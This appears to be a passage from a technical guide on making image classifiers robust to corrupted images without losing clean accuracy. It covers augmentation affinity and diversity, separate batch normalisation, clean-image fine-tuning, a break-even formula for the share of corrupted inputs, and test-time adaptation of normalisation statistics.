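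Siedel and colleagues found that longer training improved accuracy on clean images as well as corrupted ones. Going from 300 to 600 epochs raised clean accuracy from 96.5% to 97.0% on CIFAR-10, from 81.9% to 83.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 73.1% to 74.7% on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-100, this gain was larger than the half point lost by adding random erasing and two kinds of noise. The pipeline without these additions might have gained as much from the extra epochs.

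### Affinity and diversity

Another possible cause is that the training images look too different from the test images. To measure this, Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, train a network m without the augmentation a and test it on validation images before and after applying a:

$$\text{affinity}(a)=\mathrm{acc}(m,\,a(D_{\text{val}}))-\mathrm{acc}(m,\,D_{\text{val}}).$$

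If the network classifies 90% of the original images correctly and 74% of the altered ones, the affinity is −16 points. An affinity near zero means the network classifies the altered images about as accurately as the originals. Diversity is the final training loss of a network trained with the augmentation. The rationale is that more varied images are harder to fit.

Across 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, neither affinity nor diversity alone predicted clean accuracy. Several augmentations with an affinity below −15, including Cutout and rotating half of the images by 45 degrees, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than two points. Among augmentations with similar diversity, those with higher affinity did better, and greater diversity generally helped when affinity was similar. As the share of images rotated by 60 degrees grew, affinity fell steadily, but accuracy rose and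 then declined.

High affinity and high diversity are hard to achieve together. *DivAug* (2021) also found that the two conflict to some extent, and suggests there may be a best balance between them.

Variety also requires altering each image anew throughout training. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues altered each image only once and reused the result in every epoch, accuracy was almost always lower than with no augmentation.

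Affinity is more useful in practice than diversity because one trained network is enough to test many candidate augmentations. Measuring diversity takes a full training run for each one, and that run would give the clean accuracy directly. Low affinity is a reason to inspect the images, since the cause may be pictures that are difficult but correctly labelled or pictures in which the object has disappeared. The study measured only clean accuracy, so a good balance of affinity and diversity does not guarantee robustness.

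### Separate normalisation for altered images

Batch normalisation can add to the mismatch. Each layer stores running averages of the means and standard deviations of the training batches and uses them at test time. If most training images are strongly altered, these averages may not suit clean test images.

Merchant and colleagues tried to correct this by giving the network two sets of normalisation layers. They copied each batch, applied RandAugment to one copy and a weaker augmentation to the other, and sent each copy through its own set. At test time, the network used the set trained on the weakly augmented copies. The table shows the effect of the weaker augmentation on a narrow WideResNet on CIFAR-10, compared with RandAugment and ordinary normalisation.

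| Weaker augmentation | Affinity | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Flipping | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Flipping and cropping | −2.7 | +0.1 |
| AugMix | −12.7 | +0.3 |
| Flipping, cropping and Cutout | −16.1 | +0.5 |
| RandAugment | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | −25.7 | −0.3 |

Unaltered images match the test images best but gave the worst result, probably because the network overfitted to them. An intermediate level of alteration again gave the best result.

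Their further tests make it less likely that mismatched means and standard deviations cause the loss. Adding the weakly altered images without separate normalisation gave 0.3 of the 0.5 points. Separate means and standard deviations added nothing, and the remaining 0.2 points appeared only when the two sets also had their own learned scales and shifts. An engineer can therefore get most of the benefit by including milder images in each batch. Kireev and colleagues found something similar with Gaussian noise, where leaving half of each batch clean improved both clean accuracy and robustness.

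Separate normalisation can also reduce robustness. With Cutout as the weaker augmentation, error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 15.9% to 19.1% for the narrow network and from 13.2% to 17.1% for the wide one. On ImageNet, by contrast, separate normalisation raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 77.6% to 77.9% and lowered its mCE from 70.8 to 69.2. Averaging the predictions from the two sets of layers restored robustness on CIFAR-10 and kept the gain in clean accuracy, but requires two passes through the network per image.

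### Finishing on clean images

A simpler option is to switch the augmentation off before training ends. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tried various switch-off points for each augmentation and kept the best. Turning every image upside down throughout training lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by almost 50%, but doing so only for the first third of training left accuracy slightly above the baseline without the augmentation. For many other harmful augmentations, switching off only brought accuracy back to that baseline.

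They did not test these networks on corrupted images, where finishing training on clean images can lower accuracy, as it did for the network trained on Stylized ImageNet. An engineer who finishes training on clean images should save the network at several points and measure its accuracy on both clean and corrupted images at each.

### Calculating the break-even point

If a loss of clean accuracy remains, whether it is worth accepting depends on how many of the incoming images are corrupted. Let p be that share, L the loss of accuracy on clean images and G the gain on corrupted ones. Overall accuracy changes by

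$$pG-(1-p)L,$$

which is positive when

$$p>\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

On CIFAR-100, adding random erasing and noise to Siedel and colleagues' full pipeline lowered clean accuracy by 1.15 points (L) and raised robust accuracy by 1.72 points (G), so the break-even share of corrupted images is 1.15/(1.15 + 1.72), or about 40%. The addition lowers overall accuracy by 0.58 points if 20% of the images are corrupted and raises it by 0.57 points if 60% are.

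This treats all mistakes as equally costly. If a mistake on a corrupted image costs r times as much as one on a clean image, the condition becomes

$$p>\frac{L}{L+rG}.$$

The break-even share falls to 18% with r = 3, which could apply to a vehicle with less time to correct a mistake in fog. It rises to 67% with r = 1/3, which might apply if staff check every blurred picture anyway.

Variation between training runs can change the answer just as much. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points on clean images and 0.5 on corrupted ones. The differences between two single runs then have standard errors of about 0.4 and 0.7, respectively. If L is one standard error too high and G one too low, the true break-even share is 23%. If the errors are reversed, it is 61%. Averaging ten runs of each version narrows this range to 34–46%. The published scores are each the best of three runs,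 so their uncertainty is harder to calculate. In the same paper's table of additions, which uses a slightly larger set of corruptions, L is 0.48 and G is 2.23, giving a break-even share of only 18%.

The ratio is especially unstable when L and G are both small. If the engineer has an estimate of p, it is better to calculate each run's weighted accuracy and compare the averages. At the hypothetical recycling plant, the engineer could inspect 200 randomly chosen images from the belt. If 40 are visibly degraded, p is about 20%, with a standard error of about three points. The engineer should also note how badly those 40 are degraded, because the benchmark gives all five severities equal weight and a real camera may produce mostly mild corruption.

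### Re-estimating normalisation statistics at test time

The engineer may be able to avoid the trade-off by adapting the network to the incoming images. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, leave all the learned parameters alone and replace only the stored means and variances in the batch-normalisation layers. This requires no labels and no retraining. With n test images, the new mean for a feature map is

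$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}},$$

and the variance follows the same formula. N sets how much weight the training value receives, as if it came from N images. Suppose that the training mean is 4, the mean over 8 foggy images is 10, and N is 16. The new mean is (16 × 4 + 8 × 10)/24 = 6. With 48 foggy images, it would be 8.5.

For small samples, Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128. Adapting to even a single image lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. The next table gives ResNet-50's mCE after different kinds of training.

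| Training | Stored statistics | Adapted to 8 images | Adapted to thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 69.3 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

With enough images, a standard network with adaptation is more robust than an AugMix network that uses stored statistics. AugMix's advantage over standard training is about 11 points with or without adaptation, so the two work well together. Adaptation shrinks the advantage of stylised images from 7.4 points to 2.7, which hardly justifies the loss in clean accuracy. An engineer who plans to adapt the network should therefore compare augmentation methods after adaptation.

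On clean ImageNet photographs, statistics from large batches gave about the same accuracy as those stored from training, so adaptation need not reduce clean accuracy. Adapting with very small batches is risky without the stored statistics, because the batch statistics are unreliable. On ImageNet-C, adaptation without the stored statistics needed batches of about eight images to beat the unadapted network.

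The method works only when many images share the same shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet-C corruptions and severities together, error fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Adaptation lowered error on the renditions in ImageNet-R from 63.8% to 59.9%, but it did not help on ImageNetV2, and error on ImageNet-A stayed above 99%. It also did not help networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and the largest got slightly worse, with its mCE rising from 45.7 to 47.3. The method replaces batch normalisation statistics, so it cannot be used on networks without them, including most vision transformers.

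At the recycling plant, the lamps age slowly and dust stays on the lens, so thousands of consecutive images share the same tint and haze. This makes adaptation worth trying before retraining. But a lorry-load of cans would also shift the statistics, so the engineer should compute them over a period long enough to include all four kinds of item.
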